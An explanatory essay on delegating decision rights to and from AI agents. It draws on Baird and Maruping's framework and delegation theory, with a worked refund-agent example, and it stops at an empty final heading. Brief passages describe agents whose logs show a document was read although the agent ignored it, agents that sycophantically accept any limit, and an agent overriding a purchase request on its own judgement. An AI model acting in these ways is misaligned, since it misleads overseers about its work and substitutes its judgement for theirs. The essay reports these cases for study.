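# Delegating decision rights to and from agentic AI systems

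## From using software to delegating to it

A clerk in a shop's returns department uses a spreadsheet to calculate the refund owed on a coat, then decides whether to pay it. Another company delegates the whole job, including that decision, to an AI agent. An AI agent is a program, usually running on a language model, that can plan its own steps and operate other software. This one reads the customer's complaint, looks up the order, decides whether the complaint is valid and sends the money. No employee looks at the case unless something goes wrong.

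Information systems (IS) research, which studies how people and organisations work with computer systems, has decades of theory about people like the clerk and much less about arrangements like the refund agent. To fill this gap, Aaron Baird and Likoebe Maruping proposed in *The Next Generation of Research on IS Use* (2021) that researchers study delegation in both directions, from people to software and from software to people. Their framework predates the language-model agents of the mid-2020s, but researchers now apply it to those agents.

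### What researchers meant by "use"

The field's standard question was why people adopt a system and what they gain from using it. Fred Davis's 1989 technology acceptance model is the best-known answer. In the model, a person's intention to use a system depends on whether they believe it would improve their performance at work (perceived usefulness) and take little effort to use (perceived ease of use). That intention predicts actual use. Perceived ease of use also affects intention indirectly, because people tend to find a system more useful when it is easier to use. Researchers measure these beliefs with questionnaires and compare the answers with how much people then use the system. A 2003 successor, the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, added social pressure and the practical support available to the user.

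These questions suit the clerk very well but the refund agent less so. If the head of the returns department finds the agent useful and easy to run, the model would predict, probably correctly, that the department will keep it. But the model has no term for which refunds the agent refuses or how it handles a claim nobody foresaw, because the model includes only the person's behaviour.

Baird and Maruping call this the assumption of human agency primacy, meaning that the person acts and the software waits to be used. They argue that newer systems can initiate action themselves and are not always subordinate to the person. In their view, though, delegation had always been central to how people work with software, and theories of use had failed to recognise it. Even a clerk using a spreadsheet delegates the arithmetic to it, but people can now delegate much more to newer systems.

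MIS Quarterly, one of the field's main journals, published the article in a special issue on next-generation theories. The abstract first disputes the primacy of human agency, then introduces delegation as the better lens. The article is theoretical and offers concepts and some guidelines for turning them into testable models, so evidence for or against it has to come from elsewhere. In *On Writing Research Articles Well*, Baird (2021) draws on the experience of writing the article to advise others writing theory papers.

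### What passes in a delegation

*Task delegation from AI to humans* (Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues, 2023) defines delegation as "the transfer of rights and responsibilities for task execution and outcomes to another", a definition it adopts from the 2021 article. Four words in this definition need explaining.

*Rights* are permissions, such as the refund agent's permission to open customer records and move money. The most important kind here is the decision right, the authority to choose among courses of action on a given matter, such as whether to pay a refund, pay half of it or refuse it. A decision right can be narrow (refunds under £50, this month only) or wide, and it can cover how to do a task without covering what happens to the result. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial research, applies the 2021 framework in this way. The software has decision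 rights over how to carry out the task, while the user specifies the task and accepts or rejects the output. The refund company delegates more than this, because nobody there accepts or rejects each refund before the money leaves.

*Responsibilities* are the duties to complete the task and do it to a standard. Between two people, responsibility also means having to answer for the result, and this sense becomes ambiguous when one party is a program. In *Agentic Relationship Dynamics in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Svensson and Keller made the common reservation that a person can give software responsibility for executing a task, but others will usually hold the person ultimately responsible.

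*Execution* is carrying out the steps, and the *outcome* is what the steps should bring about. A printer executes, but nobody expects it to make sure that the letter persuades its reader. The refund agent's job includes an outcome, something like settling complaints fairly at a tolerable cost, and the agent has to find the steps.

An agent can execute a step without producing the intended outcome, which is a good reason to keep both "execution" and "outcome" in the definition. *Reading Is Not Using* describes a failure in which an agent completes a verifiable intermediate step, such as reading a document, without basing its judgement on what it read. The person delegating cannot see this failure from outside. A refund agent, for example, could open the returns policy, leaving a log that proves it did so, and then ignore the policy when making its decision. People outside the research field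 also seem to separate these elements. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants judged separately how much work an AI should execute, how closely people should stay involved, how much the AI should lead and who should have authority over consequential decisions.

Software that can be a party to such a transfer is called an agentic artefact. It can initiate action, and it can take on or hand out rights and responsibilities under uncertainty. Baird and Maruping have in mind tasks with ambiguous requirements, where nobody can specify the right answer beforehand. AI agents are one kind of agentic artefact. Software can be more or less agentic, and Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) describe the range in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Passive systems act only on direct input, and reactive systems meet a stimulus with a set response. More advanced systems anticipate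 a need and act without a prompt, and autonomous agents operate independently. On their account, GitHub Copilot, which follows a programmer's work and generates or changes code as the work proceeds, is agentic, but an analytical tool that produces figures only when a person starts it is not. Some writers doubt that software can take on rights or responsibilities at all. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) treats starting a program as activation rather than delegation, because a program cannot refuse.

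The party that hands over the right is the delegator, and the party that receives it is the proxy. Economists call them the principal and the agent, which gets confusing when the principal is itself an AI agent. A person or a program can fill either role. Guggenberger and colleagues give the example of breast-cancer screening software from Vara. The program decides on the mammograms it is highly certain about and refers the others to a radiologist. For the referred cases, the program is the delegator and the radiologist is the proxy.

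Baird and Maruping study the dyad, a pair made up of one person and one artefact, instead of the user alone. They describe it by what each party brings to the task and by how the two assess each other, hand over the task and keep track of it afterwards. The person is whoever works with the artefact to get something done, not the programmer who built it. This simplification soon becomes hard to apply in a company. The refund agent has a head of returns who set its limits, a finance director who pays for its mistakes, a supplier who can change the underlying model, and a customer who delegated nothing. An analyst who wants a dyad has to pick one of these people, most naturally the head of returns, and treat the others as surroundings. Svensson and Keller mention work that extends the framework from single artefacts to whole platforms, which suggests that other researchers have run into the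 same problem.

### Automation, advice and collaboration

Use is the easiest related concept to tell apart from delegation. The clerk using the spreadsheet still makes every decision about the refund and would have to explain a wrong one.

Automation is harder to distinguish from delegation. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design standard, defines the term as a device or system that independently performs a function a person used to perform. By that definition, the refund agent is also automation. The classic refinement of the concept is *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who divided a task into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and asked how far a designer should automate each. Their scale for choosing and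 acting has ten levels. At level 1, the computer offers no help. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto. At level 10, it decides everything and ignores the person.

Suppose the shop now installs a rule to pay whenever the courier's records show a parcel as lost and the price is under £20. The rule runs without anyone's approval, so it sits near the top of the scale, but the employee who wrote it had already made the decision for every future case. An AI agent differs from the rule because its instructions are loose. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents goes wrong, points out that agents interpret vague and under-specified requests, so users who delegate a task also hand over considerable authority over how to do it. The ten levels measure how much a machine does without a person,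 not how much it has to decide for itself, which for the £20 rule is almost nothing. The line between a rule and an agent is not sharp, since a rule with four hundred conditions and a statistical fraud score inside it begins to look like something with discretion.

When a program only gives advice, the person receiving it keeps the decision right. For example, a program may score a claim and recommend refusing it, but the clerk decides. The Journal of Management Information Systems' *Agentic Organizations* (2026), a call for papers with Baird among its four guest editors, accordingly excludes studies of systems that only classify, predict or recommend. But its definition of AI agents includes systems that "execute or recommend actions", so the call is not entirely consistent about systems that only recommend. A clerk who gets three hundred recommendations a day and approves them all still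 has the decision right on paper, but in practice the program makes the decisions. The call lists this habit, known as rubber-stamping, as a topic for research.

In collaboration, both parties work on the same task and adjust to each other as they go. For example, when a customer disputes the refund on a damaged sofa, the agent gathers the photographs and drafts an offer, the clerk phones the customer and changes the offer, and the agent rewrites the letter. Magentic-UI, a research prototype, lets a person and a group of AI agents plan together and divide the tasks, with guards on the agents' actions. Collaboration can include delegation. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of empirical studies, treats assigning tasks to agents as one pattern within teamwork, and the sofa case contains several small delegations.

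Svensson and Keller found this mixture in interviews with 17 second-year students in Sweden who had built software with ChatGPT, some of them also with GitHub Copilot. For one assignment, the course had forbidden them to write any code by hand. The students mostly handed tasks over outright and sometimes negotiated practices for the chatbot to follow. They then repeatedly wrote, evaluated and repaired code with it. The sample is small and the interviewer had taught part of the course, so the interviews are better evidence of what such work looks like than of how common each pattern is.

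This may not count as delegation today. Svensson and Keller treated the chatbot as an agentic artefact because it could take on a task when a student prompted it. The 2026 call for papers excludes studies of ChatGPT as a coding assistant "without delegated action". It covers software that does more, such as carrying out steps in an organisation's workflow or operating its systems. Researchers who cite the same 2021 article can therefore mean rather different things by delegation, so it helps to check which software a finding comes from.

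### AI agents in late 2026

An AI agent can now carry out many steps of a digital task without a person prompting each one, but its user often has to keep watching it, the problem that *Babysitting AI Agents* is named for. The study counts any departure from what the user expected of delegated conduct as a failure, and it looks for forms of oversight that don't require constant supervision. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents in digital, social and physical settings, reports that practical systems repeatedly turn back to people in the middle of a task. Some can pause and wait for further input, but none of the systems and standards it examined specified a general way for agents to recruit, pay and check human workers across institutions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper by Google researchers, names the lack of adaptive and robust ways of deploying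 agents as one of the main limits on their use in high-stakes work. On this evidence, the refund company could reasonably let its agent handle small, routine refunds under a spending cap, with someone checking a sample of the log, but it would be hard to defend letting the agent settle large disputed claims alone.

MIT CISR, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's research centre for information systems, says enterprises increasingly use agents for decisions ranging from highly structured operational choices to strategic judgements. But it finds little empirical evidence on how to divide decision rights between agents and people, and plans to interview senior executives about it.

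This explains much of the current interest in a framework from 2021. A manager introducing a spreadsheet needed to know whether staff would use it, but a manager introducing an agent has to decide what it may do, what it must never do, who watches it and who can overrule it. The Journal of Management Information Systems call proposes that organisations write these terms down in "delegation contracts", together with audit trails and remedies for the agent's mistakes.

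## Whether software can accept a delegation

A delegation contract needs two parties, and writers disagree about whether a program can be one of them. Baird and Maruping think it can, and much of their case against theories of use depends on that claim.

### The argument against human primacy

Set out in steps, their argument runs like this:

1. Theories of use assume that the person is always the primary agent and that software is a passive tool.
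2. Some software no longer fits that description. It initiates action, accepts responsibility for outcomes under uncertainty, and sometimes directs people.
3. A theory cannot explain the cases in which its central assumption fails.
4. Researchers should therefore build theories of delegation and study the dyad of person and artefact.

Baird and Maruping's claim is largely right about research on use, which they call the dominant paradigm in information systems, as the technology acceptance model shows. It is less true of the field as a whole. In *Artifacts that organize*, Ribes, Jackson and colleagues (2013) had already described work passing back and forth between people and machines on the Open Science Grid, a network that shares computing power among thousands of scientists. In one of their two cases, a new group of scientists gained automated access to the shared machines. In the other,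 the arrangement broke down, which exposed the work people had been doing to keep it running.

Most of the difficulty is in the second step, because "initiates" and "accepts" can mean a great deal or very little.

### Two notions of agency

The psychologist Albert Bandura gave a demanding account of agency with four parts. An agent forms intentions, including plans for carrying them out (intention). It sets goals and anticipates the results of its actions (forethought). It monitors its conduct and corrects it against a standard (self-regulation). It also examines its own thinking, motives and abilities (self-reflection).

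Bandura was writing about people, but an AI agent that buys office supplies does something resembling the first three: it writes a plan, predicts which shop can deliver by Friday, and tries another shop when a payment fails. Wissuchek and Zschech describe agentic systems as independently setting and pursuing "cascading goals", but the goals an agent sets are usually steps towards a goal that somebody gave it. Agents are weakest at the fourth, self-reflection. One of the five patterns Svensson and Keller drew from their 2024 interviews concerned the person's ability to break the chatbot out of "thought loops", which suggests that the chatbot could not reliably notice that it was stuck. More recent agents may be better at this. Even so, few systems, perhaps none, would count as agentic by Bandura's full standard.

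The sociologist Bruno Latour defines an actor much more broadly, as anything that makes a difference to what others do. Ribes and colleagues illustrate this with a hotel that wants its room keys back. The manager can remind the guests or attach a weight that makes the key unpleasant to carry. A town that wants to slow traffic can likewise post a police officer or build a speed bump, and if it builds the bump, they are willing to say that it has delegated the responsibility for regulating speed to the bump. The work then moves from the police to engineers, traffic planners and road crews.

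By Latour's standard an AI agent is an actor, but so are the clerk's spreadsheet and a speed bump. The standard therefore gives little support to Baird and Maruping, who argue that a *new* generation of artefacts differs from the passive tools before it. Latour's standard also doesn't require an actor to have discretion. A speed bump slows an ambulance as much as any other vehicle, because nobody can leave it to decide which vehicles deserve an exception.

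The 2021 argument therefore needs a notion between these two, under which an artefact qualifies if it can start acting without a prompt and pursue an outcome when nobody has specified the right answer. An observer can check both from behaviour. Whether an artefact can also *accept* the task is a separate question, and the best tools for answering it come from 1990s research on software agents.

### Weak and strong delegation

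In 1998, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone argued that computer scientists needed a theory of delegation because their idea of an "agent", something that performs a task on somebody's behalf, already relied on one. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) set out the conditions for two kinds of delegation.

In *weak* delegation, one party relies on what another will do anyway. For example, a woman might stop salting the icy path outside her house because her neighbour salts it every morning. She wants the path clear, believes that he can clear it and will do so in time, prefers to leave it to him, and plans not to do it herself. This is enough for weak delegation, even though she has not asked him and he may not know that she relies on him. All the conditions concern her state of mind, so the party she relies on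 need not have a mind.

*Strong* delegation, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call strict, requires an agreement. The neighbour knows that she is relying on him and takes the job on. He intends to do it for her and is committed to her, and each knows that the other knows this. If he then stays in bed, he has let her down, which he could not have done without the agreement.

Doherty, Heintz and Landén (2011), in *A Delegation-Based Collaborative Robotic Framework*, turned strong delegation into logic and then into working software for unmanned aircraft. They write a task as a pair, τ = (α, φ), where φ is the goal and α a plan for reaching it. Before a delegation can take place, four things must hold:

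- the delegator has the goal φ;
- the delegator believes that the proxy can do τ;
- the delegator believes that it depends on the proxy for τ;
- the proxy believes that it can do τ.

After a delegation, the proxy shares the delegator's goal, is committed to the plan and can carry it out. The delegator intends the proxy to do so. Both parties believe all of this and also believe that the proxy is obliged to the delegator to carry out the plan.

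To determine whether an aircraft "can" carry out a mission, the software breaks the mission into a tree of smaller tasks, each with constraints. In one example, aircraft must scan two areas and then fly to a destination, so both scans have to end before the flight starts. For each task, the system looks for an aircraft with the abilities and resources to do it within the constraints. An aircraft that cannot do a task itself may look for another that can. The delegation succeeds only if some set of values satisfies every constraint at once. Acceptance depends on this calculation, which can fail, so an aircraft's "yes" is evidence that the task is feasible. The same formula also covers an aircraft that delegates a task to its human operator.

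It is less clear whether a language-model agent can enter strong delegation. It can restate a request, ask about a missing detail, and decline, so the objection in *The Start Button Problem* that a program cannot refuse applies less to it than to a calculator. But a language model has no built-in equivalent of the aircraft's constraint check. It generates "I'll take care of it" the same way it generates other text, and may do so whether or not it can do the job.

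Commitment is harder still for software. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) argue in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* that someone who relies on another mind must believe that its intentions are stable. An AI agent's "intention" lasts only as long as its software keeps a record of the task. The supplier may also replace the underlying model halfway through, in which case it is not obvious that the party that accepted the task still exists.

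Strong delegation also requires each side to have some grasp of what the other believes. Falcone and Castelfranchi say in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022) that artificial agents need such a "theory of mind" to take part in social life with people. An agent that correctly guesses why a customer wrote a vague complaint behaves as if it had some of this capacity.

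A language-model agent can therefore enter strong delegation if the right behaviour is enough, but not if the conditions require real belief and obligation. Weak delegation does not quite fit either, because the user of an AI agent sets it to work, whereas the woman with the icy path never influenced her neighbour.

Whether a proxy accepts a task is separate from how much the delegator leaves open, though people often confuse the two. Falcone and Castelfranchi call a delegation closed if the delegator specifies every action. It is open if the delegator specifies only a result, or says "do this if the case arises" and leaves the proxy to judge whether it has. The proxy then has to search for a plan and choose between alternatives, and they define its discretion as the decisions that pass to it in this way, which is very close to a decision right. A company can leave enormous discretion to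 a program that hasn't accepted anything in the strong sense, while a person can accept a task that involves no discretion, such as pressing one button when told to.

### A thermostat, a routing system and a buyer

A householder sets a thermostat to 19 degrees, and at five in the morning it turns on the boiler. It has initiated an action, at least in the sense that no person chose the moment. Falcone and Castelfranchi would allow it a little discretion, since somebody has left it to test the condition for acting. It passes Latour's test because it makes a difference to what happens in the house. It fails Bandura's because, although it compares the room with a standard, it has no plan and cannot question the standard. It also cannot accept a delegation. The householder relies on it much as one relies on a neighbour who does not know he is being relied on. If a thermostat can initiate action,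 then initiating action is not enough to make software agentic, and the definition has to depend mainly on outcomes under uncertainty.

A routing system gives a van driver the next stop and changes the order when traffic builds up. The depot has delegated the order of deliveries to the system, which is a real decision with an uncertain outcome, though its objective is fixed, such as the shortest total time. Unlike a spreadsheet, the system also directs a person. Its directions are advice if the driver may ignore them, but instructions if the depot disciplines drivers who depart from the route.

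The driver can certainly accept each stop, but on Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory the system cannot delegate it. Delegating requires a goal and certain beliefs about the proxy, so a mindless thing can receive a weak delegation but cannot make one. They would presumably name the depot manager as the real delegator and the software as the manager's instrument. Doherty and colleagues' aircraft, which delegates to its operator, counts as a delegator only on a looser reading of "goal" and "belief". Software's role as delegator is therefore harder to defend on this theory than its role as proxy, although most of the argument has been about the proxy. Software that gives orders can also depend heavily on human input, as Uber's algorithms do.

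An office manager asks an AI agent for a printer that costs under £200, works with the office's computers and arrives by Friday. The agent compares models, picks one, pays and checks for the confirmation. This is open delegation, and the agent's behaviour resembles most of what Bandura asked for. The agent can also perform the outward steps of strong delegation by confirming the terms and reporting back if no printer meets them.

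What exactly it has accepted is a further problem. Falcone and Castelfranchi list several degrees of help, and each would lead to a different purchase:

| Degree of help | What the buying agent might do |
|---|---|
| Literal help | Buy a printer that meets the stated terms |
| Overhelp | Buy the printer and also order ink |
| Critical help | Get the office a working printer another way, say by renting one |
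| Hyper-critical help | Buy nothing, because the office is trying to cut spending and rarely prints |

The manager might welcome any of these or be furious. Falcone and Castelfranchi call the resulting disputes collaborative conflicts, since the proxy is trying to help. They also note that a cleverer proxy is less likely to do exactly what the delegator expected. A simple device like a thermostat avoids this problem because it only follows its setting.

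### Types of agentic artefact

Baird and Maruping distinguish four types of agentic artefacts. *Reflexive* artefacts respond to a stimulus. *Supervisory* artefacts detect departures from a norm and correct them. *Anticipatory* artefacts predict what a person will need and act on the prediction. *Prescriptive* artefacts decide what should be done, and may do it themselves or tell a person to do it.

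The routing system is prescriptive. The thermostat could be reflexive, because it reacts to a temperature, or supervisory, because it keeps the room near a target. The buying agent is prescriptive when it picks the printer, and would be anticipatory if it ordered ink before anyone noticed it was low. The types therefore work better as a list of things an artefact can do than as categories for whole products, particularly for a language-model agent that may do all four. They also don't measure discretion, since the previous section's £20 refund rule and a credit-scoring system that weighs hundreds of facts can both be prescriptive.

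In *Agentic information systems*, Holldack, Banh and Strobel (2026) also sort agentic systems into archetypes, but they seem to set a higher threshold for what counts as agentic. They contrast agentic systems, which decide independently and act in unstructured environments, with traditional systems, which mainly reacted. On that description, a purely reflexive artefact would belong with the traditional systems. In *Agentic AI*, Li, Reinhard and Leimeister (2026) use another scheme, based on capabilities. They separate "agentic IS", for which they cite the 2021 article, from the autonomous agents of 1990s computer science and from the recent literature on AI agents. A finding about "agentic" systems may therefore concern a simple device similar to a thermostat or a system that can run a purchasing department.

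### Whether acceptance needs understanding

The objection is that accepting a duty takes more than behaving as if one had accepted it. A person who accepts a duty understands what others may demand, could have said no, and can be called to account afterwards. An AI agent that buys the wrong printer loses nothing, cannot be ashamed or pay compensation, and gives up nothing by apologizing.

In *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, Castelfranchi distinguishes three forms of delegation: counting on another's action, assigning a task that the other accepts, and an "institutional" form, usual in organisations, which also passes on powers, resources and some responsibility or duty. *Delegation as a communicative act* also lists obligations among the things that delegation transfers within an organisation. The 2021 definition includes responsibilities, so the framework purports to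 cover the institutional form. The working example of the unmanned aircraft is much stronger evidence that a task has been accepted than that a duty has.

Defenders of the framework can reply that it needs only functional acceptance, which means that an artefact takes on the goal, keeps to the terms, and reports or hands the task back when it cannot finish. Researchers can observe all of this without settling what the artefact understands. In *A Logic of Delegation*, Norman and Reed give a formal version for systems that act autonomously, with precise rules for how responsibility is acquired, transferred and discharged. Companies also offer some support, since they accept duties without having minds of their own. But the comparison also helps the objector, because a company, unlike the software, has money that a court can take.

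Functional acceptance can be more than a polite name for "it usually works". In their 2000 paper, Castelfranchi and Falcone break the degree of trust in a proxy into three factors, each between 0 and 1, and multiply them:

trust = opportunity × ability × will do

"Opportunity" covers the circumstances, "ability" is competence, and "will do" is how confident the delegator is that the proxy will act. For a proxy with a mind, "will do" is the product of intending the action and persisting in it. Multiplying illustrative values of 0.95 for opportunity, 0.9 for ability and 0.7 for "will do" gives a trust value of about 0.6. This calculation assumes that the factors are independent, which makes it simpler but is often false.

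A working thermostat does whatever it is able to do, so a "will do" from it would add almost nothing. *Reading Is Not Using* describes an AI agent that opens a document and then ignores it, though it may well be able to use it. Researchers could test whether delegators predict such an agent better by judging its ability and its follow-through separately. If so, it is useful to treat the agent as a party that can keep or break an agreement, whatever is going on inside it; otherwise, describing it as accepting a delegation adds nothing.

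The functional reply succeeds for tasks and decision rights, but it does not show that software can answer for the result. Legal and moral responsibility must rest on other grounds. Baird and Maruping's second step is therefore defensible if "accepts responsibility" means taking on the work and pursuing the outcome, but not if it means that the software has become accountable.

### Whether theories of use could be repaired

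Even if some software can accept a task, theories of use might remain useful, because a theory with one false assumption can sometimes be corrected. *“Use” as a Conscious Thought* attempts such a correction. It considers the same kind of technology, which senses and adapts without explicit instructions, but draws on theories of consciousness to redefine "use" so that the word no longer implies physical contact or deliberate effort.

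Other researchers keep the concept of use because it still suits their question. *Toward Assimilated Use of Agentic Information Systems* (2025), a project with a member-owned Australian insurer, deals with organisations whose staff use agentic systems in scattered ways, and sometimes quietly because of the stigma. The project aims for use that serves the whole organisation's goals. A theory of what the software may decide would not explain why an employee hides her use of it, and even a repaired theory of use would struggle to explain which refunds an agent refuses. Baird and Maruping's third step shows that theories of use are incomplete, which is a good reason to add a theory of delegation but not to abandon the concept of use.

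The choice of the dyad needs its own defence, since nothing in the earlier steps requires exactly one person and one artefact. The dyad is a sensible place to start because it is the smallest unit in which one party can pass anything to another. But Falcone and Castelfranchi noticed that when a delegator hands over only part of a plan and leaves that part open, the proxy may not know the rest of the plan, and the delegator may not know how the proxy carries out its share. Possibly no one knows the whole plan. If the office manager's agent passes the payment to a second agent and the delivery to a third, a researcher who studies only the manager and the first agent will miss most of what happens to the printer.

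## How the delegation framework works

Baird and Maruping describe a delegation in terms of its two parties, the task, the surrounding situation and the outcome. Three mechanisms connect these elements: the parties appraise each other, distribute rights and responsibilities, and coordinate once the work has begun. Svensson and Keller explain each element before using the framework to analyse their interviews with students.

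In a hypothetical example, an American online kitchenware shop gets about 200 refund claims a day. Its customer-service manager lets an AI agent decide claims of up to $100, about 160 a day, and decides the larger ones herself.

### What each party brings

A party's endowments are its assets (what it has) and its capabilities (what it can do). The manager remembers ten years of disputes, knows which supplier packs its glass badly, and can calm a furious customer on the phone. The agent has access to the order database and can read a complaint in Portuguese at any hour. Endowments also include limits. Svensson and Keller list ChatGPT's token limit, a cap on how much text it could process at once, among its assets. "Asset" is an odd word for a limit, but the limit affected what the students were willing to delegate.

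Preferences are a party's goals and its way of deciding. The manager wants to keep customers without paying false claims, and she decides by some mixture of intuition, feeling and a rough weighing of costs and benefits. The agent's preferences come partly from her instructions and partly from its training, in which developers reward the kinds of answer that people rated highly. She has to infer these preferences from what the agent does, because a language model can give little insight into its own decisions.

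A party can be a delegator, a proxy, or both. The manager, for example, is the agent's delegator and the shop owner's proxy. The agent delegates to her when it sends her an $80 claim because the photographs are blurred, since it is passing on its own right to decide that claim. It never had the right to decide a $180 claim, so sending her one is not delegation.

### The task and the situation

The framework describes a task by three attributes and its situation by four:

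| Attribute | Meaning | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Action requirements | Whether the task takes thought (cognitive), work on a computer system (digital) or bodily action (physical) | Judging a claim is cognitive, and sending the money is digital. Inspecting a returned pan is physical, so the warehouse does it |
| Task complexity | Uncertainty, and decisions that depend on each other or change over time | Low for a parcel that never arrived, higher for a pan that "wore out too soon" |
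| Decomposability | How easily the task divides into parts | Checking the order, judging the claim, paying and writing to the customer come apart easily |
| Extrinsic incentives | Rewards from outside the task | The manager's bonus depends on refund costs |
| Stability | How little the requirements change | The refund policy changes once a year |
| Observability | How well the parties can tell what is going on from what they can measure | A log shows the evidence and the reason for each decision |
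| Controllability | How far the parties can change the inputs to get the result they want | The manager can change the limit and the instructions, but not the underlying model |

Action requirements rule out some parties, because no software in this shop can pick up a pan. Decomposability lets the manager delegate part of the job, such as checking orders, and keep the rest. It also creates a loophole, because a customer who wants $240 back can file three $80 claims, and an agent that looks at one claim at a time will pay them all.

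The 2021 attributes leave out some things a manager would want to know. *Intelligent AI Delegation* lists eleven task characteristics, including how bad a failure would be (criticality), how easily someone can check the result (verifiability) and whether anyone can undo it (reversibility). Approving a $90 refund takes nearly the same judgement as drafting a recommendation to approve it, but the shop can delete the draft and may never recover the $90. The 2021 attributes barely distinguish these two tasks, so an analyst deciding how much authority to delegate should probably add at least reversibility.

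### Appraisal

Appraisal is one party's assessment of the other's endowments, often in comparison with its own. It may be reasoned or emotional, and it changes with experience.

The comparison matters because an agent can be worse than the manager at judging claims and still be the right proxy. Baird and Maruping give no formula for this, but a simple one shows the idea. Suppose that a wrongly paid claim costs the shop its full value, *v*. Delegating the claim is cheaper when

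(agent's error rate × *v*) + cost of supervision < (manager's error rate × *v*) + cost of her time

Suppose the agent wrongly pays 4% of claims and the manager 2%. Deciding a claim takes her six minutes, or $3 of her time, and supervising the agent costs 15 cents a claim. Including the expected loss from wrong payments, a $40 claim costs $1.75 if she delegates it and $3.80 if she decides it herself. A $400 claim costs $16.15 if she delegates it and $11 if she decides it herself. The two costs are equal at about $140, so a limit of $100 is reasonable and slightly cautious.

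She won't know these error rates when she starts. She can run the agent on last year's claims and compare its decisions with those of her staff, but she also has to judge her own accuracy. That takes metaknowledge, which is knowing how likely one is to be right on a particular case. A manager who overrates her ability to spot fraud will keep claims that she should hand over to the agent.

Emotional appraisals can change much faster than the evidence does. If the agent pays $95 to an obvious fraudster, she may want to switch it off that afternoon, even though she should expect one such payment at a 4% error rate. *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that people can quickly lose trust in automation after an error they had not anticipated.

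In the framework, the agent can assess the manager as well. For example, it might learn that she answers within minutes on weekdays but not at all on Sundays, and so hold fewer doubtful claims for her at weekends.

### Distribution

Distribution transfers the rights and responsibilities, either directly or through negotiation. "Decide refunds up to $100" is a direct transfer. If the agent asks whether postage counts towards the $100 and the manager says it does, they have negotiated a small part of the terms. Either way, the manager can attach rules and limits. She might require a photograph for any claim of damage, apply the $100 limit per order instead of per claim so that several claims on one order can't exceed it, and stop all payments once the day's total reaches $5,000. In economic theories of authority, the party with the formal right to decide may not be the one that actually decides.

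A dollar limit caps the cost of a mistake but doesn't account for its likelihood. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* describes an alternative, conditional delegation, in which people and agents work out together which cases the agent can be trusted with and treat other cases differently. For the shop, the trusted cases might be lost parcels with a courier's record, at any price up to $140, but not claims that a product wore out too soon. The manager also learns what the agent is good at by working out this boundary.

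A manager can negotiate limits with an AI agent only if the agent is able to disagree. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that AI agents may be reluctant to challenge or reject a request, because their training inclines them to follow instructions and please the person asking. If an agent would accept a limit of $100, $500 or $5,000 just as readily, its agreement doesn't help the manager judge which limit is sensible.

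Explicit limits may also make people more willing to delegate. *DoubleAgents* (2025) tested a system that helps a person coordinate with other people. Over two sessions, ten participants became more willing to let it plan and execute tasks. The system combined explicit limits, policies that reflected the user's values, and displays of what was happening, so this small study cannot show which feature made the difference, or whether practice alone did.

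### Coordination

After the handover, either party can monitor progress and adjust the rules. *Intelligent AI Delegation* distinguishes continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring. With continuous monitoring, the manager would read every claim as the agent decides it, which would defeat the purpose of delegating. She could instead check eight claims each evening and have the system alert her whenever a customer files a third claim in a month.

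Coordination takes time and attention. Eight checks at six minutes each take 48 minutes a day, which is the basis for the figure of 15 cents a claim. That time is manageable for one agent, but the same checks for ten agents would fill an eight-hour day. Management researchers call the number of subordinates one person can supervise effectively the *span of control*, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* treats it as an open question for people overseeing AI agents.

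People can also stop reviewing requests closely even when they have time to do so. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user's permission before many of its actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests, which the company takes as a sign that manual review can become habitual. The figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic says. The company was also justifying a new default that lets its product run longer without asking. Still, a manager who approves 97% of claims should consider whether she is reading closely enough to catch the ones she should reject.

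Baird and Maruping name three conditions that coordination rests on:

- *Accountability* means that somebody answers for the result, in the shop usually the manager.
- *Predictability* means that the parties understand the order of tasks and events well enough to apply that knowledge to later tasks. If the agent always checks the courier's record before it pays, the manager can spot a payment that skipped this step.
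- *Common understanding* is the knowledge that the parties share. They might both know, for instance, that "damaged" includes a chipped plate but not a faded one.

The manager and the agent have to keep their common understanding up to date. If the manager promises a hotel chain an extra month for returns but forgets to record it, the agent will keep refusing the chain's claims.

Economists similarly distinguish problems that arise before an agreement from those that arise after it. Before the agreement, the delegator may not know whether the proxy has the right skills (hidden information). Afterwards, the proxy may act against the delegator's interests unnoticed (hidden action). Guggenberger and colleagues list screening among the usual remedies for hidden information and monitoring among those for hidden action. Testing the agent on old claims is a form of screening, and the evening checks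 are a form of monitoring.

### Outcomes and the next appraisal

The outcome can be that the agent attains the goal, makes progress towards it or fails. If the agent pays a valid claim, it has attained the goal. If it collects the photographs and then needs the manager to decide, it has made progress. Paying a false claim is a failure for the shop, but the customer got what he wanted, so an analyst has to specify whose goal counts.

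The delegator uses outcomes to update the appraisal, which then affects what the delegator hands over next. After three good months, the manager might raise the limit to $140. After a bad week, she might cut it to $50, which is a partial revocation.

This loop depends on which outcomes she sees. At an error rate of 4%, the agent wrongly pays about six claims a day, but her eight checks will turn up one only about every three days. She'll learn even less if she relies on complaints, because customers complain when the agent wrongly refuses them but hardly ever report an undeserved refund. An agent that pays almost everybody would therefore generate very few complaints, and a manager who judged it by complaints might raise its limit.

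### Three changes to the refund case

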